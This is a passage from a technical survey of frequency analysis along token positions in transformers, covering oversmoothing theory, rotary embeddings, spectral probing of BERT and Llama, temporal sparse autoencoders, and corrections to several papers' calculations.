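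### A low-pass filter that keeps the fastest wave

By this definition, even a wave that takes the whole text to complete one cycle is high-frequency. The definition also ignores word order. If one shuffled the tokens and rearranged the rows and columns of A to match, the theorem would still apply. The theorem proves that tokens converge on a common vector, but not that fast variation along the text disappears before slow variation.

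An attention matrix can do the reverse. Let each of eight tokens spread 90 percent of its attention evenly over the tokens at positions of the same parity (odd or even) as its own, and 10 percent evenly over the rest. All entries are positive and all rows sum to 1, so the theorem applies. But applying the matrix once keeps 80 percent of the alternation +1, −1, +1, −1 and removes every slower wave except the constant. Wi, Choi and Park (2025) restate the theorem in *Learning Advanced Self-Attention for Linear Transformers in the Singular Value Domain*, counting several of the slowest waves as low-frequency, and this matrix satisfies their version too.

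### Attention that only looks backward

Chat models generate text with causal attention, so A has zeros above the diagonal and the proof's assumption of positive entries fails. With three tokens and equal weights on everything visible, the rows are

(1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The signal 5, 0, 1 now becomes 5, 2.5, 2, then 5, 3.75, 3.17, and approaches 5, 5, 5. The tokens still converge, but to the first token's value, because that token attends only to itself and never changes, while the others keep averaging it in. The zero-frequency component rises from 2 toward 5, so repeated causal attention doesn't preserve the mean of the tokens' values.

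Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved this for causal attention in general. The share of any token after the first in the mixture falls exponentially with depth. Restricting each token to a window of recent ones only slows this, because the first token's influence still travels through the tokens in between. In many models the first token is a marker that opens every text, so a deep enough stack of pure attention would give every token the same direction, whatever the text. Working models evidently don't do this, because they have parts that the proof omits.

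### Residual connections and value matrices

One omitted part is the residual connection, through which each layer adds its output to its input. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, model a layer as

(1 − w)I + wA,

where w is the share that comes from attention. Under their assumptions, the tokens' influence collapses onto the first token if the shares w add up to infinity over the layers, and doesn't if the sum is finite. A fixed share of 5 percent would therefore still cause collapse eventually. After 32 layers, however, the direct path alone would retain 0.95³², or 19 percent, of a token's original weight. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this account matched the measured influence of input tokens much better than attention alone did, with an average distance of 0.09 instead of 0.62.

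But a mixture with positive weights can only slow the smoothing. Reversing it takes negative weights, and value matrices can supply them. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, made this the core of their reply to the theorem. Let W be the combined value and output matrix of a layer. If a pattern over tokens has eigenvalue a under A, and a direction has eigenvalue μ under W, then one layer with a residual connection multiplies that pattern along that direction by

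1 + μa.

In the first three-token example, a is 1 for the constant pattern and 0.4 for any variation around it. With μ = 0.5, a layer multiplies the constant by 1.5 and the variation by 1.2, so the variation shrinks relative to the constant. With μ = −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so the ratio of variation to constant grows by 60 percent per layer. After ten layers, the ratio is about 110 times its starting value.

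Wang and colleagues argued that residual connections amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor and so only delay collapse. The factors 0.5 and 0.8 are a counterexample. Dovonon and colleagues prove that the constant component dominates if all eigenvalues of W are positive, and that the varying component dominates if they all lie between −1 and 0. Without the residual connection, collapse is certain. Their theory assumes that one layer is repeated forever and that attention weights are positive, and it leaves out normalization and the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs).

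The same mechanism can produce an ordinary frequency filter. A head that attends only to the previous token shifts a signal by one position, which leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged, apart from edge effects. Adding the residual connection gives zₜ + c·zₜ₋₁, where c comes from the value matrix. This multiplies the constant component by 1 + c and the component that flips sign at every token by 1 − c. The layer is therefore a low-pass filter when c = 0.5, with factors of 1.5 and 0.5, and a high-pass filter when c = −0.5, which swaps the factors.

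Normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard length, can also stop the collapse. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) gives an example with causal attention in which three tokens settle stably into three directions at least 90 degrees apart.

### What trained models do

Dovonon and colleagues measured oversmoothing in trained models in three ways: the ratio of non-constant to constant components, the average cosine similarity between tokens (1 if all vectors point the same way), and the effective number of dimensions the tokens occupy. In four image models trained on ImageNet, all three moved toward oversmoothing with depth, although the effective number of dimensions stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a small image model trained on CIFAR100, all three moved away from oversmoothing. In Crammed BERT, a language model trained on a single graphics card, all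 three rose and fell with depth.

These results support the claim that transformers are not inherently low-pass. The paper's breakdown by layer type is less favorable to attention itself.

| Model | Change in non-constant/constant ratio from attention layers | Change in cosine similarity from attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR100) | −0.165 | +0.040 |
| ViT-B (ImageNet) | −0.535 | +0.163 |
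| ViT-L (ImageNet) | +0.008 | +0.072 |
| DeiT3-L (ImageNet) | −1.012 | +0.211 |
| Crammed BERT (text) | +0.994 | +0.263 |

Attention made tokens more similar in direction in every model, including the two unmodified models not shown here. In ViT-Ti, the MLPs more than offset this, raising the ratio by 0.425.

In Crammed BERT, attention raised both the ratio and the similarity, which seems contradictory. Both can rise because only the ratio depends on the vectors' lengths. Two tokens that point the same way with lengths 1 and 9 have a cosine similarity of 1 but a ratio of 0.8. Massive activations could therefore make a sequence appear to vary rapidly even when nearly all its tokens point in one direction.

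All of these models read in both directions. For causal language models, the best evidence comes from Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026). *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* examined LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, and separated the effect of each head's value and output weights from that of its averaging. The weights made tokens less similar, and the averaging then made them slightly more similar than at the start. Replacing the learned attention with a uniform average over all visible tokens increased the similarity much further. Trained heads smooth less partly because many tokens attend almost entirely to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing.

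Attention in language models tends to smooth differences between tokens, but only mildly, and other parts of the network counteract this. Attempts to correct the smoothing suggest that causal models lose little from it. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (Choi, Wi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the attention matrix A with a learned combination of A, its powers and the identity, which can amplify differences between tokens as well as reduce them. The paper reports an improvement of 6.25 percent on language understanding tasks but only 0.31 percent on causal language modeling.

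### Rotary frequencies

Attention involves frequencies of another kind, which come from how models encode position. Many language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed of rotation. As Chachamovits writes it out, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n is, up to a constant scale,

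Σ |qⱼ| |kⱼ| cos(φⱼ + (m − n)θⱼ),

where φⱼ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation and θⱼ is the speed of pair j. In the standard setup, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, a full circle in about 6 tokens. The slowest turns by about 1/10,000 radian per token and needs some 63,000 tokens.

If the arrows start out aligned, the cosine for the fastest pair is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at one token, −0.42 at two and −0.99 at three. For the slowest pair, it is still 0.995 at 1,000 tokens. Fast pairs are therefore good for picking out an exact distance, and slow pairs for comparing content regardless of its position.

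In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found this division of labor in Gemma 7B, an open Google model. Heads that always attend to the current token or to the previous one rely mostly on the fastest pairs. Most other heads have their largest queries and keys in the slow pairs, which Barbero and colleagues suspect carry meaning.

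The evidence for the positional role is strong. Such heads could be identified from their use of fast pairs, and there is a proof that no head can produce these patterns without a positional encoding. The evidence that slow pairs carry meaning is weaker. In 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, not rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text. Not rotating the fastest quarter instead gave 4.459, also slightly better than full rotation. On a second dataset, stopping the slowest quarter made almost no difference (6.442 against 6.443). The test also leaves the coordinates in place and only stops their rotation, so it can't show what information they hold.

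Rotary frequencies describe how attention scores vary with the distance between query and key, not how the residual stream varies across tokens. If every token had the same residual-stream vector, the activation matrix H would contain only the zero-frequency component, but the attention scores would still vary with distance at every rotary frequency. Filtering fast variation out of H therefore doesn't disable the fast rotary pairs, and a finding that slow pairs carry meaning would not imply that slow variation in H does.

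### Where an edited band goes

If a filter removes one frequency band from the residual stream at some layer, the band stays absent until a later layer writes to it. Later layers don't process each frequency separately, so they can restore the missing band, and the edit can also change other bands.

Some of this mixing happens even if the attention weights stay fixed. Equal causal averaging turns the alternation 1, −1, 1, −1, … into 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0, 1/7, 0 over eight tokens, which raises the mean from zero to 0.21. Unlike the fixed-coefficient causal filters described earlier, this average covers more tokens at each step, so its effect on a wave depends on position.

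In practice the content-dependent weights change too. Suppose a head attends over ten tokens and gives a score of 2 to the one where the user states an opinion and 0 to the others. Softmax gives that token 45 percent of the attention. If the filter lowers its score to 0, its share drops to 10 percent. Everything the head copies from that token shrinks accordingly, including information that was entirely outside the filtered band.

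MLPs mix frequencies even though they process each token separately. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces negative values with zero. It turns the alternation +1, −1, +1, −1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant of 0.5 plus an alternation of ±0.5. Filtering out the alternation before the ReLU therefore also removes the constant after it. If later layers used that constant to control how readily the model agrees with the user, this high-frequency edit would change a behavior that depends on the zero-frequency component.

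One can measure how far an edit spreads across frequencies by running the model on the same text with and without the filter, subtracting the activations at each later layer, and taking the spectrum of the difference. If the difference covers all frequencies by the last layer, a change in the model's answers doesn't show that the behavior occupied the filtered band.

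## Probing and classification with filtered activations

Most studies that filter activations along token positions do not change the running model. Researchers copy the activation matrix H, filter the copy, and train a probe (a small classifier) to read a property from the filtered copy. If the probe succeeds on one frequency band and fails on the others, the property is readable from that band.

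### Five bands in BERT

Tamkin and colleagues started this line of work with BERT-Base, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. They kept one of five DCT bands at a time, ranging from low (periods of 1,024 tokens or longer) through mid (31 to 114 tokens) to high (2 to 8 tokens). They then trained a linear probe to predict a label from each token's filtered vector alone.

The three tasks differ in how often the label changes within a text. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word with its grammatical category, such as past-tense verb. Dialog act classification labels each utterance in a conversation by what it does, such as apologizing or hedging, and every token in the utterance gets the same label. Topic classification labels all the tokens in a post with the newsgroup it comes from, out of 20.

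Part of speech was easiest to read from the high band, dialog acts from the mid band, and topic from the low band. Compared with unfiltered vectors, the best band for each task did worse on part of speech, about as well on dialog acts, and much better on topic. *Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) repeated the part-of-speech and topic experiments and found the same pattern. Topic accuracy rose from 41.3 percent with unfiltered vectors to 71.2 percent with the low band, while part-of-speech accuracy fell from 95.8 percent to 90.7 percent with the best single band.

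They also replaced the fixed bands with a filter that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every frequency while the probe trains. It reached 72.1 percent on topic and 95.9 percent on part of speech. For part of speech, it favored high frequencies but kept some low ones, probably because whether "run" is a noun or a verb depends partly on the rest of the sentence. With a multilingual BERT and six languages, the learned filter raised accuracy from 44.1 to 56.3 percent on judging whether one sentence implies another, and from 57.4 to 64.3 percent on sentiment. Accuracy on three word-level tasks changed by less than a point. For a given task, the filters overlapped by 94 to 98 percent between languages.

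### What the filter itself contributes

The 30-point gain on topic may come partly from the filter moving information between tokens, not only from removing noise. The low band keeps only the mean and half a cycle of one slow wave, so each token's filtered vector is close to an average over the whole post. A probe on the filtered vector for "the" therefore has access to information from the entire post, while a probe on the unfiltered vector has only what BERT stored at that word. The obvious comparison is a probe on the plain average, with no Fourier transform. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues note that their results explain why simple averages can work well on such tasks.

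Some of the low scores also follow from the arithmetic of filtering. In the low band, all tokens of a sentence have nearly the same vector, so the probe must assign nearly all of them the same part of speech. In the high band, every coordinate averages to zero over the text, so a linear probe's average score for each topic is the same for every post. The high band may still contain topic information that a linear probe can't recover, because words like "orbit" and "goalie" indicate the topic but appear only briefly.

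Sentence length is a further complication. The 38,200 part-of-speech training examples match the number of sentences in a standard split of the dataset, and most sentences are far shorter than 512 tokens. A 30-token sentence has only DCT indices 0 to 29, so it has nothing in the high band, which begins at index 130, unless it is padded with dummy tokens. With padding, the filter mixes the sentence with the dummy tokens.

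### Training BERT with the filter in place

Tamkin and colleagues also built the filters into the model as a "prism layer". They divided the 768 coordinates into five nearly equal sectors and filtered each sector to keep only one frequency band. They added this layer after BERT's last layer and trained the model for another 50,000 steps to fill in masked words in Wikipedia text. For comparison, they gave an unmodified BERT the same extra training.

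| Probing task | BERT | BERT with prism layer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Dialog acts | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Part of speech | 95.9% | 94.4% |

The sectors specialized as intended. The slowest sector alone gave 45.1 percent accuracy on topic and 16.8 percent on part of speech. The fastest gave 5.3 percent on topic, about chance for 20 newsgroups, and 84.1 percent on part of speech. The prism model also assigned higher probabilities to missing words when the researchers masked 100 consecutive words so that only distant context could help.

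An operation that takes little compute gives token vectors a large gain on topic and loses 1.5 points on grammar. But BERT trained with the filter in place, so it had 50,000 steps to move information into the bands that the filter keeps. Placing a prism layer after every BERT layer worked less well, with 45.2 percent on topic, 51.8 on dialog acts and 94.0 on part of speech. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that filtering deep inside the network reduces its effective capacity. Filtering would probably do more harm in a finished chat model.

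### When the model is a decoder

Chat models are decoders, meaning transformers with causal attention, so the activation at each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. Only the activation at the last word of a post can draw on the whole post, whereas in BERT even the activation at the first word can reflect the post's topic.

Cagnetta and Acevedo show this consequence in a five-layer decoder trained on 32-token strings. They generated the strings from a binary tree in which each hidden symbol produces two symbols on the level below. The code for the hidden symbol that produced tokens 1 and 2 appears at token 2, once the pair is complete, and persists to token 3 in the second layer. Slow components in a decoder therefore lag behind the text they describe. A filter that extracts the slow component at a given token captures information about earlier text, including part of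 the previous phrase.

The spectrum has a similar overall shape in both kinds of model. *Fourier Transformer* (2023) found that in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the word embeddings have nearly equal power at all token-position frequencies, and power shifts toward low frequencies in deeper layers. *FreqKV* (Kai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same shift in the keys and values of Llama 2 7B, averaged over 1,000 news articles. Topic probably also varies slowly and grammar quickly in both kinds of model, since Cagnetta and Acevedo cite work on sparse autoencoders in which semantic features vary slowly and lexical and syntactic features vary quickly.

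Kai and colleagues interpret the lower half of the spectrum as global meaning, partly because replacing 1 percent of the words with synonyms changed it less than it changed the upper half. But a change at a single token disturbs all frequencies about equally, and the same disturbance changes a stronger signal proportionally less. For example, if an unrelated disturbance adds power 0.1 to a band with power 9, the cosine similarity between old and new is 0.99. For a band with power 1, it is 0.95. The synonym test would therefore give the same result even if neither half had any particular meaning.

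*Interpreting Transformers using Spectral Analysis*, a Stanford course project by Jha, Mohanty and Garg, misreads its results in a similar way. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to rate reviews, and measured its spectrum on one 200-word review. The high band accounted for 67 percent of the spectrum in the first layer and 47 percent in the last, and they concluded that single words matter most for sentiment. However, the high band covers 382 of the 512 indices, so it would hold 75 percent of a flat spectrum. The measured spectrum therefore tilts toward low frequencies, increasingly so with depth. They also matched a peak with a period of about nine tokens to the words at positions 8 and 9, but a wave's period does not identify a position in the text.

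### 360 runs with a low-pass filter

In *The Hidden States Cookbook*, Bogachov, Letov and Zhao tested filtering on a decoder, Llama 3.2 1B. They used it to recognize what a user wants from a short query, such as unblocking a card's PIN. The two datasets, BANKING77 and CLINC150, have 77 and 150 such intents. The researchers made noisy versions of the queries by adding greetings, self-corrections, follow-up questions and other chatter.

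An optional low-pass filter first keeps only the lowest 40 percent of frequencies in the final layer's vectors (periods of about five tokens or longer). Pooling then combines the query's vectors into one by taking the mean over tokens, the maximum of each coordinate, the last token, or a weighted average with learned weights (attention pooling). These four methods, each with and without the filter, make eight configurations, and the model's default classifier is a ninth. Testing them on two datasets, under two noise conditions and with ten random seeds, takes 360 runs. Each run also fine-tuned a small set of added weights inside Llama. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 100, without and with the filter.

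| Pooling | BANKING77, clean | BANKING77, noisy | CLINC150, clean | CLINC150, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88.7 → 82.2 | 86.4 → 86.4 | 83.1 → 83.3 | 83.7 → 83.8 |
| Maximum | 89.6 → 89.1 | 88.9 → 88.4 | 88.3 → 86.8 | 88.9 → 87.8 |
| Last token | 90.8 → 90.4 | 90.0 → 89.3 | 89.6 → 87.0 | 88.8 → 87.7 |
| Attention | 90.7 → 84.5 | 90.3 → 90.2 | 88.8 → 86.8 | 89.3 → 88.3 |

The filter lowered the score in 14 of 16 comparisons and raised it by less than 0.2 points in the other two, so it didn't usefully remove conversational noise. Learned weights on tokens worked much better. On the noisy data, attention pooling beat mean pooling by 3.9 and 5.6 points. This makes sense because a greeting occupies particular tokens rather than a particular frequency band.

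Averaging Llama's activations over tokens did worse than taking the last token in all four conditions, by 2.1 to 6.5 points. In BERT, the low band, which is close to an average over tokens, beat individual tokens by 30 points on topic classification. One would expect this difference because Llama is a decoder. Its last token's activation already draws on the whole query, so there is less to gain from averaging.

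### A mean that should not have changed

On clean BANKING77, the attention-pooling score fell from 90.7 to 84.5, which Bogachov and colleagues attribute to the loss of high frequencies that distinguish intents. On the noisy version, the score fell only from 90.3 to 90.2. They suggest that the filter mostly suppressed noise there, but the mean-pooling results make this hard to believe.

A low-pass filter keeps the zero-frequency component, so it doesn't change the mean over all positions. Mean pooling should therefore produce the same vector with and without the filter. The gradients should also be identical, so fine-tuning should proceed the same way, apart from rounding. Three of the four conditions fit this prediction, with changes below 0.2 points. On clean BANKING77, however, the score fell from 88.7 to 82.2. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is almost nine times its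 standard error over the ten seeds.

Padding is one possible cause. Processing 48 queries at once normally requires padding the shorter ones to a common length. The study's formulas exclude this padding from the mean but not from the filter. Suppose four real tokens have the value 1 and four padding tokens have the value 0. A filter that keeps the mean and the slowest wave changes the real tokens to 0.75, 1.10, 1.10 and 0.75. This preserves the mean over all eight positions, 0.5, but lowers the mean over the real tokens from 1 to 0.93. The size of the error depends on the longest query in the batch, so the same query can get different vectors in different batches. But padding would presumably occur in all four conditions, and only one shows a large change.

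A programming error could also change the mean. For example, PyTorch's standard Fourier function transforms the last axis by default, and in this setup that axis holds the coordinates instead of the tokens. But such an error should affect every condition too. One could check both possibilities by running the released code on a single query without padding and comparing the means.

Differences in training might have amplified a small error, but they can't have caused it if the pooled vectors were identical. Mean pooling used almost the same amount of computation with the filter (3.96 × 10¹⁷ operations) as without it (3.97 × 10¹⁷), so the filtered runs didn't stop early either.

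Mean pooling lost 6.5 points in this condition, and attention pooling, which is also a weighted average over tokens, lost 6.3. Maximum and last-token pooling lost only 0.6 and 0.4. The two large drops probably have the same cause, and the missing high frequencies can't explain the drop for mean pooling. The fall from 90.7 to 84.5 is therefore poor evidence that fast variation carries intent. The smaller losses of 1 to 3 points on CLINC150, seen in every method except mean pooling, are better evidence, although padding could contribute to them too.

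### WavePhaseNet

In *WavePhaseNet*, Kasubuchi and Fukiya (2026) propose adjusting frequency bands to remedy hallucination. Their design applies a DFT to the token embeddings along the text, adjusts each band according to its meaning, and transforms the result back before the attention step. In this design, low frequencies represent topic and intent, middle frequencies represent discourse structure, and high frequencies represent syntax and expression.

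The meanings assigned to the bands are assumptions. The supporting example splits a sentence into four parts, "Japan's / capital / is / Tokyo", assigns three invented numbers to each part, and shows that the DFT followed by its inverse returns the original numbers. This is true of any twelve numbers, including random ones, so the example can't show what a band means.

Another example applies a mask to the same sentence. The mask keeps wave 0, which is supposed to hold the topic, halves waves 1 and 3, which are supposed to hold tone, and deletes wave 2, which is supposed to hold abrupt syntax such as negation. But wave 2 is the first token minus the second plus the third minus the fourth. The sentence contains no negation, yet its weights on wave 2 are 0, −1.0 and −0.6, so the mask deletes something else. The printed result is also wrong, because its first coordinate should be 0.875, 0.375,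 0.625, 1.125, but Kasubuchi and Fukiya give 0.125 and 0.875 for the middle two tokens.

They also argue that about 3,000 of GPT-4's dimensions (24,576 by their estimate) are enough to preserve meaning. The argument takes a law for how power declines with frequency along the text but adds up the power over embedding dimensions, which confuses two axes of H by treating dimension number 3,000 as wave number 3,000. Their percentages don't follow from the law either. With an exponent of 1.1, the lower end of their range, the first 1,024 components would hold 80 percent of the power, not the 55 to 60 percent they give.

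Kasubuchi and Fukiya propose evaluating their design with perplexity, a consistency score and several ablations, but report no results. The probing results on BERT lend some support to the idea that topic information changes slowly across tokens while grammatical information changes quickly. No comparable results support the idea that negation has its own frequency band, or the claim that adjusting bands would reduce hallucination.

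### Information that the model does not use

A probe can detect information that does not affect the model's behavior. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a truthfulness probe in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features once by how closely they align with the probe and once by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

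Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model kept giving valid answers, so the flips were not a sign of general damage. The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, regardless of which answer was correct.

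Other studies also find a gap between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) could still read the right candidate from the final layer on 73.9 percent of the questions where a model had picked the wrong one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered the relation between a concept and its parent category from four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions involved had little effect on the words the model predicted. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers trained on bracket sequences and likewise separates variables that a probe can decode from those the model uses.

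Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping certain middle-layer activations in vision transformers that count objects changed the count, even though probes could decode little about the count from those activations. A model may therefore depend on a frequency band even if every probe fails on it.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and this problem is worse for frequency bands than for ordinary activations. An ordinary probe takes as input a vector that the next layer also receives, while a low-band probe takes a weighted sum over all positions, which the model may never compute. A decoder often can't compute this sum because it includes later tokens.

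Testing whether a model uses a frequency band requires removing the band and letting the model continue, as researchers have done with the Fourier components of numbers in arithmetic. Kai and colleagues do something close to this test for frequencies along token positions. Whenever the key-value cache is full, their method applies a DCT along the tokens and drops half of the spectrum. It leaves the first four tokens unchanged because models attend to them strongly. On three summarization datasets, Llama 2 7B scored 25.5, 21.8 and 26.9 when the method kept only the low-frequency half, and 14.2, 16.5 and 15.6 when it kept only the high-frequency half. With an uncompressed cache, the ordinary model scored 27.3, 20.8 and 25.8.

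This is good evidence that slow variation in keys and values matters for summarizing long texts. But the models were fine-tuned to work with the compressed cache, and the compression also halves the number of stored positions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of each band. A filter on the residual stream of an unmodified model could have quite different effects.

### Labels have a frequency of their own

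Researchers know in advance that topic changes slowly across a text and part of speech changes quickly, so it isn't surprising that the low-frequency band predicts topic best and the high-frequency band predicts part of speech best. They don't know in advance how quickly an unwanted behavior such as sycophancy changes.

Labeling whole replies as sycophantic or not favors the low band, because the label is constant within each reply. The low band can perform best even when the behavior is a brief event. Suppose half of all replies are sycophantic, each reply has 50 tokens, and a sycophantic reply contains a spike of height 10 at one random token. Every token also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe on single unfiltered tokens can detect the spike but does no better than chance on the other 49 tokens, so its accuracy is about 51 percent. Averaging over the reply shrinks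 the spike to 0.2 and the noise to 0.14, and a probe on the average reaches 76 percent.

The low band would appear to encode sycophancy, although the spike has the same power at every frequency. Subtracting the mean would lower the spike only from 10 to 9.8. Token-level labels that mark where the model begins to give in would avoid this mistake.

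## Features learned to change slowly or quickly

A fixed DCT band uses a cutoff chosen in advance and applies it to every direction in the activation matrix H. Researchers can instead train a dictionary of directions in which some features change slowly along the text and others change quickly. Three recent variants of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) do this.

### What an ordinary SAE ignores

An ordinary SAE computes feature strengths fₜ from the activation hₜ of a single token and reconstructs the activation as Dfₜ, where the columns of D are the feature directions. Training minimizes

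Σ ‖hₜ − Dfₜ‖² + β·R(fₜ),

summed over tokens, where R penalizes having many active features. Every term involves one token only, so shuffling the training tokens would leave the loss unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read the loss in Bayesian terms. A sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities, so the SAE in effect assumes in advance that the features at one token are independent of those at any other, and that every position needs about the same number of them.

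Activations don't behave this way. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions along which activations vary grows with position in the text. The vectors of the preceding 500 tokens can express up to 80 percent of the variance of the current one. (In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture 22 percent of evenly spread variance.)

Features aren't independent even when an SAE treats them as independent, because the activations it reads already carry context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* measured how much of the signal along a feature's direction remains a given number of tokens after the feature fires. In ordinary SAEs, the remaining signal fell as a power of the distance, with an exponent of 0.32 in natural documents and about 0.9 in texts spliced together from unrelated sentences. By those exponents, 26 percent of the one-token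 value remains after 64 tokens in natural documents, compared with about 2 percent in spliced texts.

Treating each token separately harms what an SAE's features represent more than it harms reconstruction. When the same researchers let a trained SAE also use the previous token's features, its reconstruction error fell by less than 1 percent. But *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of features in a public SAE for Gemma that respond to the word "the". Such an SAE is little help in telling whether a conversation is about medicine.

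### Making neighboring tokens agree

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE assigns a fifth of its 16,000 features to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. The high-level features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and all features together must then reconstruct it more fully. A third term in the loss compares neighboring tokens. Training draws N pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts. If s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the high-level features of the later token in pair i and the earlier token in pair j, the term for pair i is

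−log( e^s(i,i) / Σⱼ e^s(i,j) ),

and a mirror-image term swaps the roles of the two tokens.

Suppose a batch contains two pairs. If the high-level features match perfectly within each pair and don't overlap between texts, the similarities are 1 within pairs and 0 between texts, and the term equals 0.31. If the features are the same everywhere, all similarities are 1 and the term rises to 0.69. The loss is therefore lower when features stay constant within a text and differ between texts, which prevents the trivial solution of features that never change.

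The researchers trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and Gemma 2 2B. The Temporal SAEs explained 94 percent of the variance in Pythia's activations and 75 percent in Gemma's. One baseline, BatchTopK, is an ordinary SAE that keeps about 20 active features per token, and it explained 95 and 76 percent. The other, the Matryoshka SAE, uses the same nested reconstruction as the Temporal SAE but does not compare neighboring tokens, and it explained 95 and 75 percent.

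Probes used the features at each token of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAE features did much better than both baselines on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. In Pythia, replacing the contrastive term with a plain penalty on differences between neighboring tokens lowered accuracy by 7 points on subject and 10 on question. Comparing each token with a random one from the preceding couple of dozen, instead of the one just before, raised accuracy by 11 points on question and lowered it by 10 on part of speech.

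The low-level group holds less information about subject matter than the high-level group, but both groups represent grammar about equally well, so deleting the high-level group would probably damage grammar too.

Whether the high-level features actually change slowly depends on who measures them and how. Bhalla and colleagues averaged each feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the jump in the activation. In Pythia, they found 0.09 for the high-level features and 0.17 for the low-level ones. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* retrained the method on the same layer and found the reverse order, with 0.18 for high-level and 0.11 for low-level features. In Gemma, both papers found 0.10 for high-level and 0.15 for low-level features.

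Bhalla and colleagues also took a Fourier transform of each feature along the text and divided the power in the upper half of the frequencies by the power in the lower half. A constant feature would score 0 and a single spike about 1. The high-level group scored 0.75, close to the 0.77 of the corresponding group in the Matryoshka SAE. The way the ratio was calculated may partly explain the small difference. If the calculation split the transform's full output, whose second half mirrors the first, the ratio would stay near 1 for any feature with a small mean. A wavelet version of the ratio shows a clear difference, with 3.85 for the high-level group and 7.94 for the Matryoshka group.

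### Splitting off what the context predicts

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method of Lubana and colleagues, writes each activation as

hₜ = D(pₜ + nₜ) + error,

where p is a predictable code and n a novel one. An attention layer computes p as a weighted average of the codes of earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE encoder then computes n from whatever p leaves unexplained. The loss is the squared error plus a sparsity penalty on n alone, so p may use thousands of features at once. "Predictable" is a slightly generous word, because the current activation helps choose which earlier tokens to average. In the conference version, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) renamed the method "Temporal SAE", which invites confusion with that of Bhalla and colleagues.

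They trained it on a billion tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations. On web text it explained 79 percent of the variance, the same as BatchTopK. The predictable code accounted for 80 percent of the size of the reconstruction but alone explained only 17 percent of the variance, which is possible because a component that hardly changes can be large and still contribute little variance. The novel code explained 66 percent.

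In one test, they defined slow and fast by frequency across token positions. They applied a Fourier transform to the activations along the text and split the spectrum at the frequency that leaves equal energy on both sides. They then compared each half with the codes using CKA, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical structure.

| Code | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
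| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Ordinary SAEs represent the fast-changing half better than the slow-changing half, and the new method separates the two. In 50 synthetic stories, two tokens had much more similar predictable codes when they belonged to the same event. In chat transcripts, the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, even though the method was trained on a model without chat tuning.

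The slow component may carry grammar as well as topic. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but this becomes clear only at the second "the". Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the codes for subject and verb changed a lot between versions in the ordinary SAEs and the novel code, but hardly at all in the predictable code. They argue that this stability reflects the correct parse.

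### A timescale for each feature

The Persistent SAE requires no division into groups. Each feature has a state s, updated at every token from the feature's new activation u:

sₜ = λ·sₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)·uₜ.

Each feature's state is the causal exponential average described earlier, but with a separate coefficient λ for every feature. The decoder reconstructs the residual stream from these states, and training adjusts the λ values and the directions together to reduce the reconstruction error. The loss has no term that rewards smoothness. A feature with λ = 0 depends only on the current token. A cosmology feature in Gemma has λ = 0.918, so its state halves in about eight tokens if the feature stops firing.

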